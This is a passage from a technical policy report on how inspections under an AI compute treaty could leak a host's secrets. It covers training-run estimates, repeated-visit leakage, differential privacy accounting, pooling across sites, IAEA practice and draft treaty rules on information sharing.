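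A report can make an outsider more confident in an estimate without narrowing it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a data center's power is between 170 and 180 megawatts, and a 20 percent chance that this estimate is mistaken and the power is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 300 megawatts. An official report then places the power in a band from 150 to 200 megawatts. If the estimate were mistaken, the report would give that band only a quarter of the time, so seeing it raises the outsider's confidence from 80 percent to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25), or about 94 percent. This is a reason to score leakage by the outsider's confidence as well as by the width of the range.

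### Estimating a training run

As in the example of the three papers, the size of a training run is the number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time. Suppose outsiders know that a site has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. They think that the chips all worked on one run, that utilization was between 25 and 50 percent and that the run took 60 to 120 days. The low estimate is

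100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.25 × 5.18 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations.

The high estimate assumes 50 percent utilization and 10.4 million seconds, which gives about 5.2 × 10²⁶. That is four times the low estimate, because utilization and time are both doubled.

If an inspection report then discloses that utilization was 40 percent, the range narrows to 2.1 to 4.1 × 10²⁶ operations, and its upper end falls from four times the lower end to twice. If a power log also gives the dates of the run, the outsider can calculate a single number. Neither disclosure would be needed to show that the run exceeded a treaty limit of 10²⁶ operations, because the whole original range is already above it.

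Real estimates start with more uncertainty. Satellite-based power estimates can easily be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction. If the chip count is off by that much, the ratio between the highest and lowest estimates doubles again, to about eight. Even the chips' peak speed depends on the number format the company uses in training, because chips work faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones.

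A single official figure would probably help outsiders most if it were for utilization, which cooling equipment and customs records do not show. Baker and colleagues list utilization among the unsolved problems of verification because researchers still need a way to estimate the best utilization a workload could achieve and the power it would use at that level.

### How good the public estimates are

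In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, which made it possible to check some public estimates of training runs. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reported that this was far below what outsiders had assumed. Their estimates had typically been too high, probably because they shared assumptions about chips and training methods, so their errors did not cancel out.

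One true figure can therefore correct many estimates. The day after the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of AI training, revised several of his guesses about the Claude Opus 4 models in a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed none of the quantities in this table.

| Nesov's guess | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
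| Computing power, in H100 chips | about 50,000 | about 25,000 |
| Parameters active at one time | 650 billion | about 450 billion |
| Training tokens (pieces of text) per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Utilization when estimating the cost of serving users | 60–70 percent | perhaps 40 percent |

These guesses are linked by a common rule of thumb that training takes about 6 operations per active parameter per token. With 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, that gives 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The new guesses give 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion, or about 7 × 10²⁵, which is under the disclosed limit. Nesov also lowered his expectations for Anthropic's next big run from 6 × 10²⁷ operations in the 8-bit format to 1.5 × 10²⁷ in the 16-bit format.

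The new guesses may be wrong too. Anthropic had said "most" models without naming them, so Nesov had to decide which ones it meant. Many other combinations of model size and training data would also fall below 10²⁶. His change of number format also conflicts with Epoch AI's belief that most of the largest training runs use 8-bit numbers. A rival with good engineers could probably rule out some of the combinations, and would be able to rule out more with a utilization or chip figure from an inspection.

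This gives a host reason to score outsiders' estimates against the truth. Suppose the true size of a run is 8 × 10²⁵ operations and outsiders are confident that it is between 1.3 × 10²⁶ and 5.2 × 10²⁶. A release that moves them to an equally wide range around the right value has leaked a lot, but a measure based only on width would record no leakage. The first true figure a secretive host releases may also reveal more than the next several, since it corrects assumptions that outsiders have used throughout their estimates. Kaplan remarked that AI labs rarely share this kind of data, so many of those assumptions are still untested.

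### The Nth Country Experiment

In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a weapons lab in Livermore, California, began testing whether a country without nuclear weapons could design one from public information. It assigned young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb with a militarily useful yield. Three took part in all, mostly two at a time. They could use libraries and the laboratory's computers, but no secret documents.

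To test a component, the physicists described the experiment on paper, and laboratory staff with access to secrets worked out what would have happened and told them. The physicists chose the implosion design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium, because the alternative seemed too easy to prove much. They finished in April 1967 after about three person-years of work. Most of the assessment in the laboratory's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967) is still secret, but its experts apparently judged the design credible.

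The experiment is good evidence that officials can misjudge a baseline. A few capable people with a library could work out much of what the government guarded about bomb design. The experiment's design is also worth copying, because the laboratory had people attempt the inference instead of asking experts whether they thought it was possible.

The experiment still involved only one team and one problem, and nobody built the bomb. A real country would also have needed plutonium, which is much harder to get than a design. For every simulated test, people who knew the secrets gave the physicists an accurate answer that they couldn't have found in a library. These answers let the team drop a bad idea without building anything. Inspections could help a rival in a similar way if they provided accurate answers about the host's data centers every quarter.

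### What AI changes

Three person-years was once a serious obstacle. Outsiders left most public fragments unread because reading them took too long, so a host could reasonably hope that nobody would compare a county's generator permits with a supplier's annual report. Hosts now have much less reason to hope for that. Epoch AI already uses AI tools to find and search local permit databases, with some manual checking. According to Stewart, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did.

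An old puzzle in cryptography shows that a published fragment can go unexplained for years before someone makes sense of it. Widely used American standards for elliptic-curve cryptography depend on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000. Some people suspected a backdoor. Others followed an employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase, and searched for the phrase without success. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the answer in under half an hour. It said the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and wrote about it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026).

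AI can also find a secret by comparing two harmless versions of something. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, an AI model that anyone can download used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Comparing the code before and after a patch shows where the flaw was.

Both problems had answers that were easy to check. A model could try many ideas and keep the seed that matched the published number or the attack that worked. Guesses about a rival's training recipe are harder to test. AI may produce a hundred plausible explanations for why a company bought a certain type of network switch, with no evidence to show which is right. The baseline will therefore probably rise fastest for secrets that outsiders can check against an exact figure.

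The exact chip counts in the four-site regime could serve as such a figure. Suppose a site reports 48,312 chips, which is 671 × 72. One of Nvidia's server racks holds 72 chips. If the site used 8-chip servers instead, its total would be a multiple of 72 only about one time in nine, so the count favors the 72-chip rack over 8-chip servers by about nine to one. The rack type would suggest the chip model, its speed and its power use. If the host rounded the count to 48,000, it would reveal much less, and an inspector could still check for a large undeclared delivery almost as well.

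## How leakage adds up over repeated visits to one site

Rounding a chip count may protect a host well at one visit, but inspectors would return under a treaty. In the four-site regime, each site receives 12 visits in three years. Suppose one of these sites has 180,008 chips, draws 312 megawatts and spends 60 percent of its chip time on training. Computer scientists developed the mathematics for estimating its cumulative leakage, mostly to protect encryption keys and the people in statistical databases.

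### Averaging away the noise

Suppose the noise in the reported training share has a standard deviation, or typical size, of 10 percentage points, and the host draws new noise at every visit. The first four reports might be 52, 71, 64 and 49 percent. Each is more than 3 points from the true share, but their average, 59 percent, is within 3 points of it.

Averaging works because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Statisticians describe noise by its variance, the square of the standard deviation, which is 100 here. The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of n reports has a variance of 100n. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves 100/n. The typical error of the average is the square root of that:

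error = 10/√n percentage points

The error is 5 points after 4 visits and 2.9 after 12. If the treaty required daily reports, the error would fall to 0.5 points after a year, and outsiders would know the share almost exactly. Each report reduces the error by less than the one before, because halving the error takes four times as many reports. The twelfth visit reduces it by only 0.13 points.

The calculation assumes that the share stays constant and that the host adds fresh noise to each report. If the host reused the same noise for as long as the share was unchanged, every report would be identical and averaging them would reveal nothing more.

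### Values that drift across a boundary

If the site always draws 312 megawatts, its power band is the same at all 12 visits, so the last 11 reports add nothing to the first.

A drifting value is less safe. Suppose the site's power grows by 4 megawatts a quarter, from 312 at the first visit to 356 at the twelfth. The first ten reports put it at 300 to 350 megawatts and the last two at 350 to 400. An outsider who knows the growth rate, perhaps from counting new cooling units in satellite images, can work out that the power at the tenth visit was between 346 and 350 megawatts, because it was below 350 then and had reached at least 350 one quarter later. Subtracting nine quarters of growth puts the first visit between 310 and 314. The outsider can do the same for every other quarter, narrowing each range from 50 megawatts to 4.

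Ordinary fluctuations can have a similar effect without any growth. Suppose the power varies around a fixed average with a standard deviation of about 10 megawatts, and 3 of the 12 reports fall in the band above 350. If the variation follows a bell curve, about a quarter of readings should be more than 6.7 megawatts above the average, so the average is probably near 343, give or take 4. Rounding therefore hides a site's average power better when that average is in the middle of a band than when it is near an edge.

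### Subtracting one visit from the next

Differencing means learning a hidden value by subtracting or comparing two released values. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer who pays for health insurance and may see how many employees are having cancer treatment. The total alone identifies nobody, but if it goes up on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that this person is ill.

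An upgrade can expose a data center in the same way. Suppose the host reports 180,008 chips at the fifth visit and 216,872 at the sixth. Neither number is a multiple of 72, so neither alone suggests Nvidia's 72-chip racks. But the difference is 36,864, or 512 × 72, so the host has probably added 512 of those racks to a building full of older 8-chip servers.

Subtraction works less well on rounded values. If the upgrade moves the site from the 300-to-350 band to the 350-to-400 band, the increase could be anything up to 100 megawatts. Divided among the new chips, that is up to 2.7 kilowatts each, which hardly narrows down the chip model.

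Noise also hides where the new chips went at first. If they all went into training, the training share would rise from 60 to 66.8 percent. But if outsiders compare one report from before the upgrade with one from after it, the noise in the two reports produces an error of about 14 points. Using all 12 visits, five before and seven after, reduces the error to 5.9 points, so a rise of 6.8 points could still easily be chance. With 90 daily reports on each side, the error would fall to 1.5 points, and outsiders could be fairly sure where the new chips had gone.

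Differencing also means an outsider needs to know less about the site. Rakotonirina and Köpf, in *On Aggregation of Information in Timing Attacks*, studied attackers who try to recover an encryption key from how long a computer takes to use it. These attackers don't know how much of each time is irrelevant overhead, but they can compare times, and any constant overhead cancels in the subtraction. In the same way, an outsider who doesn't know how much power a site uses for lighting can still learn from the change between two readings if that amount stays constant.

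In this model, attackers do much better when they can vary one part of the computation while the rest stays constant. The number of measurements they need can then grow linearly with the number of parts instead of exponentially. For a data center, this suggests that an inspector who is allowed to ask for one hall to be switched off during a power reading will learn far more than one who reads the same meter every quarter.

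### Overlapping totals

An inspector who can choose which halls' power draws are added together may be able to work out each hall's draw from the totals alone. Suppose halls A and B together draw 130 megawatts, B and C draw 150, and A and C draw 120. These totals sum to 400 and count every hall twice, so the three halls together draw 200 megawatts. Subtracting each pair's total from 200 gives 70 megawatts for C, 50 for A and 80 for B.

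Adding a little noise to each total does not stop an inspector from working out individual entries if the inspector can ask for enough totals. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, studied a database of n secret yes-or-no entries and an attacker who receives noisy totals for many overlapping groups of entries. They proved that the attacker can reconstruct nearly the whole database unless the noise is at least on the order of √n. If a host marked each of 10,000 racks as training or not training, √n would be 100, so an error of two or three racks in each total would protect very little.

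Such attacks work on real data. According to the privacy blog *Ted is writing things*, US Census Bureau scientists attacked some of the bureau's own 2010 statistics and succeeded much more often than they had expected, so the bureau changed its methods for 2020. The four-site regime is not open to this attack because it releases only one training share per site each quarter, but a treaty that let inspectors choose which halls, racks or hours to add up would be vulnerable.

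### Counting bits

A host can limit the total leakage even if it can't foresee every subtraction. Twelve different yes-or-no questions have 2¹² = 4,096 possible sets of answers, so they can release at most 12 bits, and they can release all 12. In *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing*, Terauchi and Antonopoulos describe a system that gives only one of two answers each time, yet reveals a secret of any length to an attacker who asks about each bit in turn. An inspector who asked three such questions per visit would need 67 visits to learn the 200-bit recipe, which is almost 17 years of quarterly inspections at one site or about two months of daily checks.

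Asking the same question again releases much less. If the fact has not changed and the host answers exactly, 12 answers contain one bit in total, the same as the first answer alone.

Randomized answers fall in between. Suppose that at each visit the inspector picks a chip at random and the host reports whether it was training at noon. With a constant share of 60 percent, each answer is "yes" with a probability of 0.6, whatever the earlier answers were. The order of the answers is therefore meaningless, and an outsider can learn about the share only from the number of yeses. That number can be anything from 0 to 12, which makes 13 possibilities, so the 12 answers together release at most

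log₂(13) ≈ 3.7 bits.

Even 1,095 daily answers of this kind would release at most log₂(1,096), or about 10 bits, while 1,095 different questions could release 1,095.

Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, proved limits of this type for encryption systems that randomize their inputs so that an attacker cannot control them. In his doctoral thesis, Goran Doychev gives a general formula for such systems. If each observation has b possible outcomes and the attacker makes n observations, the leakage is at most

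(b − 1) × log₂(n + 1) bits.

With two outcomes and 12 observations, the formula gives the same 3.7 bits. A refusal to answer is a third outcome and doubles the limit to 7.4 bits. The formula isn't useful when there are many outcomes, because the limit it gives is too high. For a training share reported in whole percentages, the limit is 370 bits, but 12 such reports can hold only 80.

The low ceiling on leakage also holds only if the secret stays the same and the randomness in each answer is independent of the rest. If an inspector rewords a check every quarter, the host should count each version as a different question.

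A system that is secure for one use may not be secure for many. Birgisson and Sabelfeld found in *Multi-run security* that programs that pass a common security test for one run can leak an entire secret when an attacker runs them repeatedly with new inputs. Better cryptography does not fully solve this. *BlindStep* (2026), a design for joint computation on private data, limits what each use reveals to authorized outputs and some technical details, but repeated outputs from related data may still reveal rough facts about that data. Even a zero-knowledge proof reveals that a statement is true, though nothing more, so proofs of 12 different statements could release 12 bits.

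### How much better an outsider can guess

The number of bits in the answers is the most that could leak. Methods from the field of quantitative information flow measure the actual leakage by comparing what an outsider believes about a secret before and after seeing the answers.

Ellis and Lin's *Access Granted, Privacy Lost* gives an example with four suspects who are equally likely at first. After some observations, their probabilities are 70, 15, 10 and 5 percent. Shannon entropy, which is the average uncertainty in bits, falls from 2 to 1.32, so by this measure 0.68 bits have leaked. Leakage can also be measured by the chance of guessing correctly in one try, which rises from 25 to 70 percent. That is a factor of 2.8, or about 1.5 bits (log₂ 2.8), more than twice the entropy figure for the same evidence.

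Köpf and Smith's bounds use the second measure, called min-entropy leakage. A leak of 3.7 bits means an outsider's chance of a correct first guess is at most 13 times higher than before. If the secret is one of 1,024 equally likely settings, 12 randomized answers to the same question can raise that chance from about 0.1 percent to at most 1.3 percent. Ten exact answers to well-chosen questions could raise it to 100 percent.

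An attacker can have a high chance of guessing correctly even when the average loss of entropy is modest. Ellis and Lin simulated 16 users of Microsoft Teams whose encrypted traffic showed only when somebody was online, typing or sending a message. The average loss was about 1.2 of the 4 bits of entropy, but the simulated attacker named the right user 54.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.25 percent by chance. Because the users were simulated, this is better evidence about how the measures differ than about any real system. It suggests that a host should not rely on average entropy when one correct guess would be harmful, as it might be for the date of a training run.

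However many visits take place, the total leakage cannot exceed the initial uncertainty about the secret. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) confirms this limit for several observations of one secret. Leakage may also stop well below the limit, because repeated noisy observations never separate two secrets that produce the same pattern of results, as Boreale, Pampaloni and Paolini proved in *Asymptotic Information Leakage under One-Try Attacks*. Suppose a host might be using any of 16 equally likely recipes, which produce only four different patterns in the power reports. After enough visits, an outsider will know which pattern applies but will still have to guess among the recipes that produce it. The chance of guessing correctly settles at 4/16, or 25 percent.

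The outsider's chance approaches this limit exponentially fast. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, in *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics*, found the same exponential loss of privacy for a wide range of leakage measures. If every recipe produced its own pattern, the limit would be certainty, however noisy the reports. Backes and Köpf (2008), in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, reached that conclusion about randomized encryption systems, where the usual defense slows the leak but an attacker with enough measurements eventually learns everything the measurements can reveal. Making different recipes look identical to the inspector's instruments therefore protects a host for longer than adding noise does.

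### Differential privacy

The host can't calculate what an outsider can guess without knowing what the outsider already believes, and it usually doesn't know that. Differential privacy avoids this problem by limiting how much a noisy report can favor one version of the host's data over another, whatever else the outsider knows.

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. Let D and D′ be two versions of the data that differ in one protected unit, such as one person's record. Let M be the procedure that turns data into a noisy report. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible reports,

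Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) limits the privacy loss, and a smaller value means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare failures, and many systems set it to zero.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no report can be more than e^0.1 ≈ 1.105 times as likely under one version as under the other. An outsider who thought the two versions equally likely will be at most 52.5 percent sure of either after seeing the report. Differential privacy also limits leakage as defined in quantitative information flow, according to *A Graph Symmetrisation Bound on Channel Information Leakage under Blowfish Privacy* (2020). But a procedure can have low average leakage and still fail differential privacy, which is the stricter test.

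The noise in the training share fits this framework if it follows the Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve that designers often use. Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 10 points has a scale of 10/√2, or 7.1 points, and ε is the change that the host wants to hide divided by this scale. The ε per report is therefore 0.1 for a change of 0.7 points, equivalent to about 1,300 of the site's chips, and 0.7 for a change of 5 points.

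### Adding up the cost of many releases

Composition is the set of mathematical rules for adding up the leakage of several releases. The simplest rule follows from multiplying probabilities. If each of 12 independent reports can shift the odds by a factor of at most e^0.1, all of them together can shift the odds by at most that factor multiplied by itself 12 times, which is e^1.2, or 3.3. An outsider who began at 50 percent can reach at most 77 percent. For k releases with the same ε, the rule is

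total ε = k × ε.

This remains true if the inspector chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, as a real inspector would.

Steinke compares the total to a monetary budget. Allocating more ε to one report makes it more accurate but leaves less for the others. The parties to a treaty could similarly agree on a leakage budget, a limit on cumulative leakage that every release would count toward.

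For 1,095 daily reports at ε = 0.1, simple addition gives about 110. That total assumes the worst possible luck. Steinke shows that 12 reports can reach the maximum of 1.2 only if all 12 noise values fall on the same side, which happens once in 4,096 series. For 1,095 reports, it will in practice never happen. The advanced composition theorem takes advantage of this by ignoring outcomes with a tiny probability δ. Kairouz and colleagues quote it in this form:

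total ε = k × ε × (e^ε − 1) + ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ))

For daily reports and δ = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, the first term is 1,095 × 0.1 × 0.105 = 11.5. In the second term, ln(1/δ) is 13.8, so the square root is about 174 and the term is 17.4, which brings the total to about 29. Steinke proves a slightly tighter bound, which replaces the first term with kε²/2 and gives 23. Kairouz and colleagues found the exact optimal bound, which is harder to calculate.

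| Rule (ε = 0.1 per report, δ = 10⁻⁶ except for simple addition) | 12 quarterly reports | 1,095 daily reports |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 1.2 | 110 |
| Advanced theorem, as Kairouz and colleagues quote it | 1.9 | 29 |
| Advanced theorem, Steinke's version | 1.9 | 23 |
| Exact optimum | 1.2 | about 21 |

The advanced theorem gives a larger upper limit than simple addition for 12 reports, and a smaller one only from about 35. Both limits are valid, so the host can always use the smaller one. Researchers are still working on tighter rules, and *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) lists a long series of improvements.

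Even with better accounting, the guarantee for daily reports remains weak. A total ε of 29 allows the odds to shift by a factor of about four trillion, and a total of 21 allows a factor of more than a billion. These are upper limits, and the actual leakage may be far lower, but the host could no longer promise that. To keep the total for 1,095 reports at 1.2, the host would have to lower each report's ε to about 0.007 and raise the noise to about 150 percentage points, which is more than the full 0-to-100 range of the reported quantity.

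### Choosing what to protect

Ordinary differential privacy protects individual records in a dataset, but a training recipe is a property of the whole dataset. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor) describes the purpose of a private database as letting analysts learn about the population while protecting the individuals in it. An AI company has nearly the opposite problem, because it wants to hide the pattern across all the records and may not care about any one of them.

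Suppose a host keeps records of a million training jobs and reports their average learning rate, a setting that controls how quickly a model changes during training. Removing any one job can change the average by at most a millionth of the setting's possible range, so adding noise with a scale of one hundred-thousandth of the range is enough to protect each job at ε = 0.1. The host could truthfully claim strong differential privacy while revealing its usual learning rate to rivals almost exactly.

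The host has to redefine the protected unit so that D and D′ differ in the secret itself, which can require a lot of noise. To hide a difference of 5 percentage points in the training share at ε = 0.1 per report, the noise must have a standard deviation of about 71 points. To hide the share completely, so that 0 and 100 percent look nearly the same, the standard deviation must be about 1,400 points, which would make the report useless to the inspector as well as to a spy.

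No mathematical rule can reveal the training share to an inspector and also keep it secret from that inspector. The host can do better by protecting a unit that the treaty does not need to reveal, such as a single customer. A customer who rents 1,000 chips, for example, accounts for about 0.56 percent of the site's capacity. With noise of 10 points, the privacy loss about whether those chips are training is ε = 0.08 per report, or a little under 1 for all 12 reports. If the customer rents 50,000 chips, the loss is 3.9 per report, and a few visits could reveal whether those chips are training.

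*Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) extends the composition rules to other definitions of the protected unit, including cases where each question depends on earlier answers. The host must still express the privacy losses in common terms before adding them, because the ε for hiding a customer and the ε for hiding the start date of a training run do not add up to a meaningful total.

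Most of the regime's releases have no useful ε. An exact chip count contains no noise, so it distinguishes 180,008 chips from 180,009 with certainty, and the privacy loss is infinite. A power band has the same problem at its edges, since 349 and 351 megawatts always produce different reports. Differential privacy can account for the noisy training share, but the host needs to measure leakage from the other releases in bits or by having analysts make trial guesses. Neither measure can be added directly to ε.

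### When secrets expire

Leakage can stop building up before a treaty ends. Backes and Köpf note that an attacker can measure an encryption key only as many times as the system reuses it. The same limit applies to a host's plans. If the host sets its training share once a year and chooses each new value independently of the old one, only four quarterly reports measure each value. The error then never falls below 5 points, and the cost of hiding the 0.7-point change is 0.4 instead of 1.2. Daily reports would give outsiders 365 measurements of each value, so changing it once a year would not help much.

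Most plans change gradually. Suppose the training share moves up or down at random by about 5 points each quarter. Old reports then become less relevant, so the outsider has to give more weight to recent ones. With the best possible weighting, the error settles at about 6.2 points, however many quarterly visits follow. With daily reports and the same rate of change, it settles at about 2.3 points.

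The harm from a leak can also fall while the outsider's knowledge stays the same. Suppose a secret loses half its commercial value each year, and the host discounts the ε of each past report at the same rate. At ε = 0.1 per quarterly report, the discounted total is 0.55 after 12 visits and would level off at 0.63 if the visits never stopped. If they stopped after the twelfth, the total would fall by half over the next year. The discounted total only estimates harm. The mathematical guarantee for the original secret is still 1.2, because the outsider keeps copies of the reports.

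The host should be careful about treating a secret as expired. Physical weak points can outlast the three years, so leakage about them from all 12 visits counts in full. Training recipes usually expire only in part. If the host changes 5 of a recipe's 20 settings for the next model, 50 of the recipe's 200 bits become obsolete, but anything an outsider has learned about the other 150 is still correct.

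## How leakage adds up across sites and among those who share the findings

Besides the 12 visits to one site, the inspector makes 36 to the host's other three data centers, and the reports from all 48 visits may end up in one file. A host that reviews each site's releases separately will miss anything an outsider can learn only by comparing sites.

### Subtracting known sites from a total

Call the sites A, B, C and D, where A is the one with 180,008 chips. Suppose the host is a state, these are its only declared data centers, and D serves an intelligence agency. The host withholds D's chip count from the published findings but releases the other three counts and a national total. Anyone can then calculate the number of chips at D:

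612,728 − 180,008 − 120,960 − 245,376 = 66,384

That is 922 × 72, which points to Nvidia's 72-chip racks, although the host has released nothing about D itself.

Rounding helps only a little. If the host rounds all four published figures to the nearest thousand, each can be off by up to 500, so the result can be off by up to 2,000. An outsider would calculate 67,000 and know that the true number was between 65,000 and 69,000. This hides the type of rack but not the size of the site. To hide the size, the host also has to withhold either the total or a second site's count. If it withholds a second count, subtraction gives only the sum of the two missing sites. Withholding the total may fail if someone can estimate it from import data.

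### Pooling noisy reports

If all four sites spend the same share of chip time on training, the 48 noisy reports all measure the same number. Averaging them cuts the 10-point error to 10/√48, or 1.4 points, compared with 2.9 points for the 12 reports from one site. For a small change made at every site, adding the four sites' privacy losses also raises the total from ε = 1.2 to 4.8. In the worst case, an outsider who was 50 percent sure of the change beforehand could become 99 percent sure, compared with 77 percent from one site's reports.

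If each site has its own training share, pooling the reports reveals the average across the sites to within about 1.4 points but adds no information about site A. The host therefore needs to know which of its secrets are local and which are company policy, because a local secret leaks only through that site's 12 reports, while a company policy leaks through all 48.

Pooling also makes changes easier to detect. Suppose that halfway through the three years, the host moves 7 percent of its chip time at every site from serving customers to training. Comparing six reports from before the change with six from after, at one site, gives an error of 5.8 points, so a 7-point rise could easily be chance. Pooling all four sites reduces the error to 2.9 points, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time.

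### Following chips from one site to another

Suppose the inspector visits site A on January 10, April 10 and July 10, and site D on February 1 and May 1. A still has all its chips on April 10. On May 1, D has 18,432 more chips than it had on February 1, and on July 10, A has 18,432 fewer than it had on April 10. Each site's record alone dates the change only to within about three months. Together, the records show that the chips probably moved in the three weeks between April 10 and May 1.

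A rival might conclude that the host was gathering chips at D for a large training run that would start in May. The host may only have been closing a hall at A for repairs, but a rise in D's training share over the following quarters would make the first explanation more likely.

Some proposals would make such moves much easier to follow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Each state would update a register of its chip clusters at least every 90 days, including the chips' locations, identifiers and connections, and would give at least 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. If a host wants to keep others from learning the start date of its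 next big project to within two weeks, the notice could reveal the date before the project began.

### Using one company's papers to read another's records

When one company publishes its methods, it can help inspectors infer what a more secretive rival is doing. Suppose an open company has a site with 100,000 chips, and inspectors record its power draw in the 100-to-150-megawatt band all spring and the 50-to-100 band all summer. The company later reports in a paper that it did pretraining in the spring and reinforcement learning in the summer. A secretive rival has 100,000 chips of the same type, and its site drops from the higher band to the lower one in November. An inspector with both companies' records can guess that the rival has just finished pretraining.

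One example is weak evidence, since the rival may have switched off a hall. The guess would be stronger if several open companies showed the same pattern. The secretive company can't find this problem by reviewing its own releases, because the information needed to interpret them is in someone else's paper.

### Who can combine the records

All four methods require someone to keep the records in one place, and an international institution would hold more of them than two governments that inspect only each other. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) studied 99 verification arrangements in past treaties and found that institutional inspectors tended to have access to broader areas, whereas states inspecting each other looked more closely at particular items. Institutions also carried out 9 of the 13 challenge checks. Broad access is probably better for comparing sites,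 while close access is probably better for learning the details of one site.

The recipients of the findings can also pool their reports. Suppose the host reports site A's training share to four governments and adds fresh noise to each government's copy. After 12 visits, each government's own estimate has an error of 2.9 points. If the governments pool their 48 reports, the error falls to 1.4 points, the same as from pooling reports on four identical sites. The host can prevent this by giving every government the same noisy figure.

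Giving several recipients identical copies of the findings does not increase the number of bits released, but each recipient can combine its copy with different private information. One government may have thermal satellite images, and another may have interviewed a former employee of the host. Together they may be able to work out a secret that neither could alone. A host that tests leakage only against the best-informed government will miss this risk, so it should also test against groups that are likely to cooperate. It usually can't check who shares what, so a cautious host would assume that allies share everything.

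### How the IAEA evaluates a state

The IAEA deliberately combines records. Its inspections once focused mainly on nuclear material at declared sites. In the 1990s, after undeclared material and activities were discovered elsewhere in some states, the agency began to consider each state as a whole, according to its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022).

The agency collects three types of information about each state:

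- reports and declarations from the state itself
- findings from the agency's own work, such as inspections, camera footage and laboratory samples
- other information, such as scientific papers, trade data, satellite images and tips from other governments.

The first two types make up most of the information. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives the annual volume as around 700,000 entries in nuclear accounting reports alone. Specialists check each item for errors, then look for contradictions. For example, they match one facility's report of a shipment with the receiving facility's report, including when the shipment crosses a border. They also compare what two states declare about joint research. One check uses a directory of radiotherapy centers, because some medical equipment contains depleted uranium that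 should appear in a state's inventory.

A separate evaluation group for each state then assesses everything together. If something doesn't fit, the agency asks the state to explain and may send inspectors. Several layers of review follow, and the result supports the agency's annual conclusion about the state. The agency also routinely uses satellite images to plan visits, according to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*. In 2018, the IAEA completed MOSAIC, a modernization of its safeguards computer systems.

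The agency gives the information only to staff who need it for their work, keeps it on a separate network, and binds employees to secrecy even after they leave. These measures reduce the risk that a file will reach outsiders, but they do not stop the evaluation group from drawing inferences, which is its job.

Some member states questioned the whole-state approach in 2013, and the agency held six technical meetings with members between January and July 2014. It assured them that the approach would not require any state to provide more information. That assurance only partly addresses a host's worry about a mosaic, because an inspector can learn more from the same reports by analyzing them together. A treaty for AI would need to limit how inspectors use information as well as what they collect.

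Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, argues that the IAEA works because it compares the three streams. She suggests AI versions of several of its tools, including confidential hardware inventories and a database of open-source information about AI models and chips. She thinks the database is feasible soon because it would need no government's consent. She wants it to be public, so rivals could search it too, which would raise the baseline.

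### What two draft treaties would share

The MIRI draft would put the United States and China in charge of an executive council and create a technical body to coordinate verification. Another draft, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an agency called the ISIA. The two drafts use nearly the same language in places, but their rules on information differ in one important way. The table compares the MIRI draft with the other draft's *Article X*, which covers information and challenge inspections.

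| Rule | MIRI draft | Draft on the book's website, Article X |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of secrets | The information division takes precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets | Same duty |
| What inspectors pass to the council after a challenge inspection | Only what is pertinent to the agreement | Only what is pertinent to the treaty |
| Who approves a challenge inspection | The council, by consensus | The council, by majority |
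| Who carries it out | Inspectors approved by the inspected and requesting states | ISIA officials approved by both states |
| What goes to US and Chinese national verification efforts | Everything the technical body receives or generates | No such rule |

The last row matters most for leakage because, under the MIRI draft, the technical body "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC". The rule covers declarations, monitoring data, inspection results and chip registers. A French data center's records would therefore go to both governments, whose intelligence services could combine them with anything else they knew. Other states would receive less, although the council could give selected states sensitive information so they could join its discussions.

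Scher and colleagues propose this rule because they doubt that either power would trust an international body's conclusions without doing its own analysis. With the full records, each power could check whether the body had missed or concealed something. They also list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

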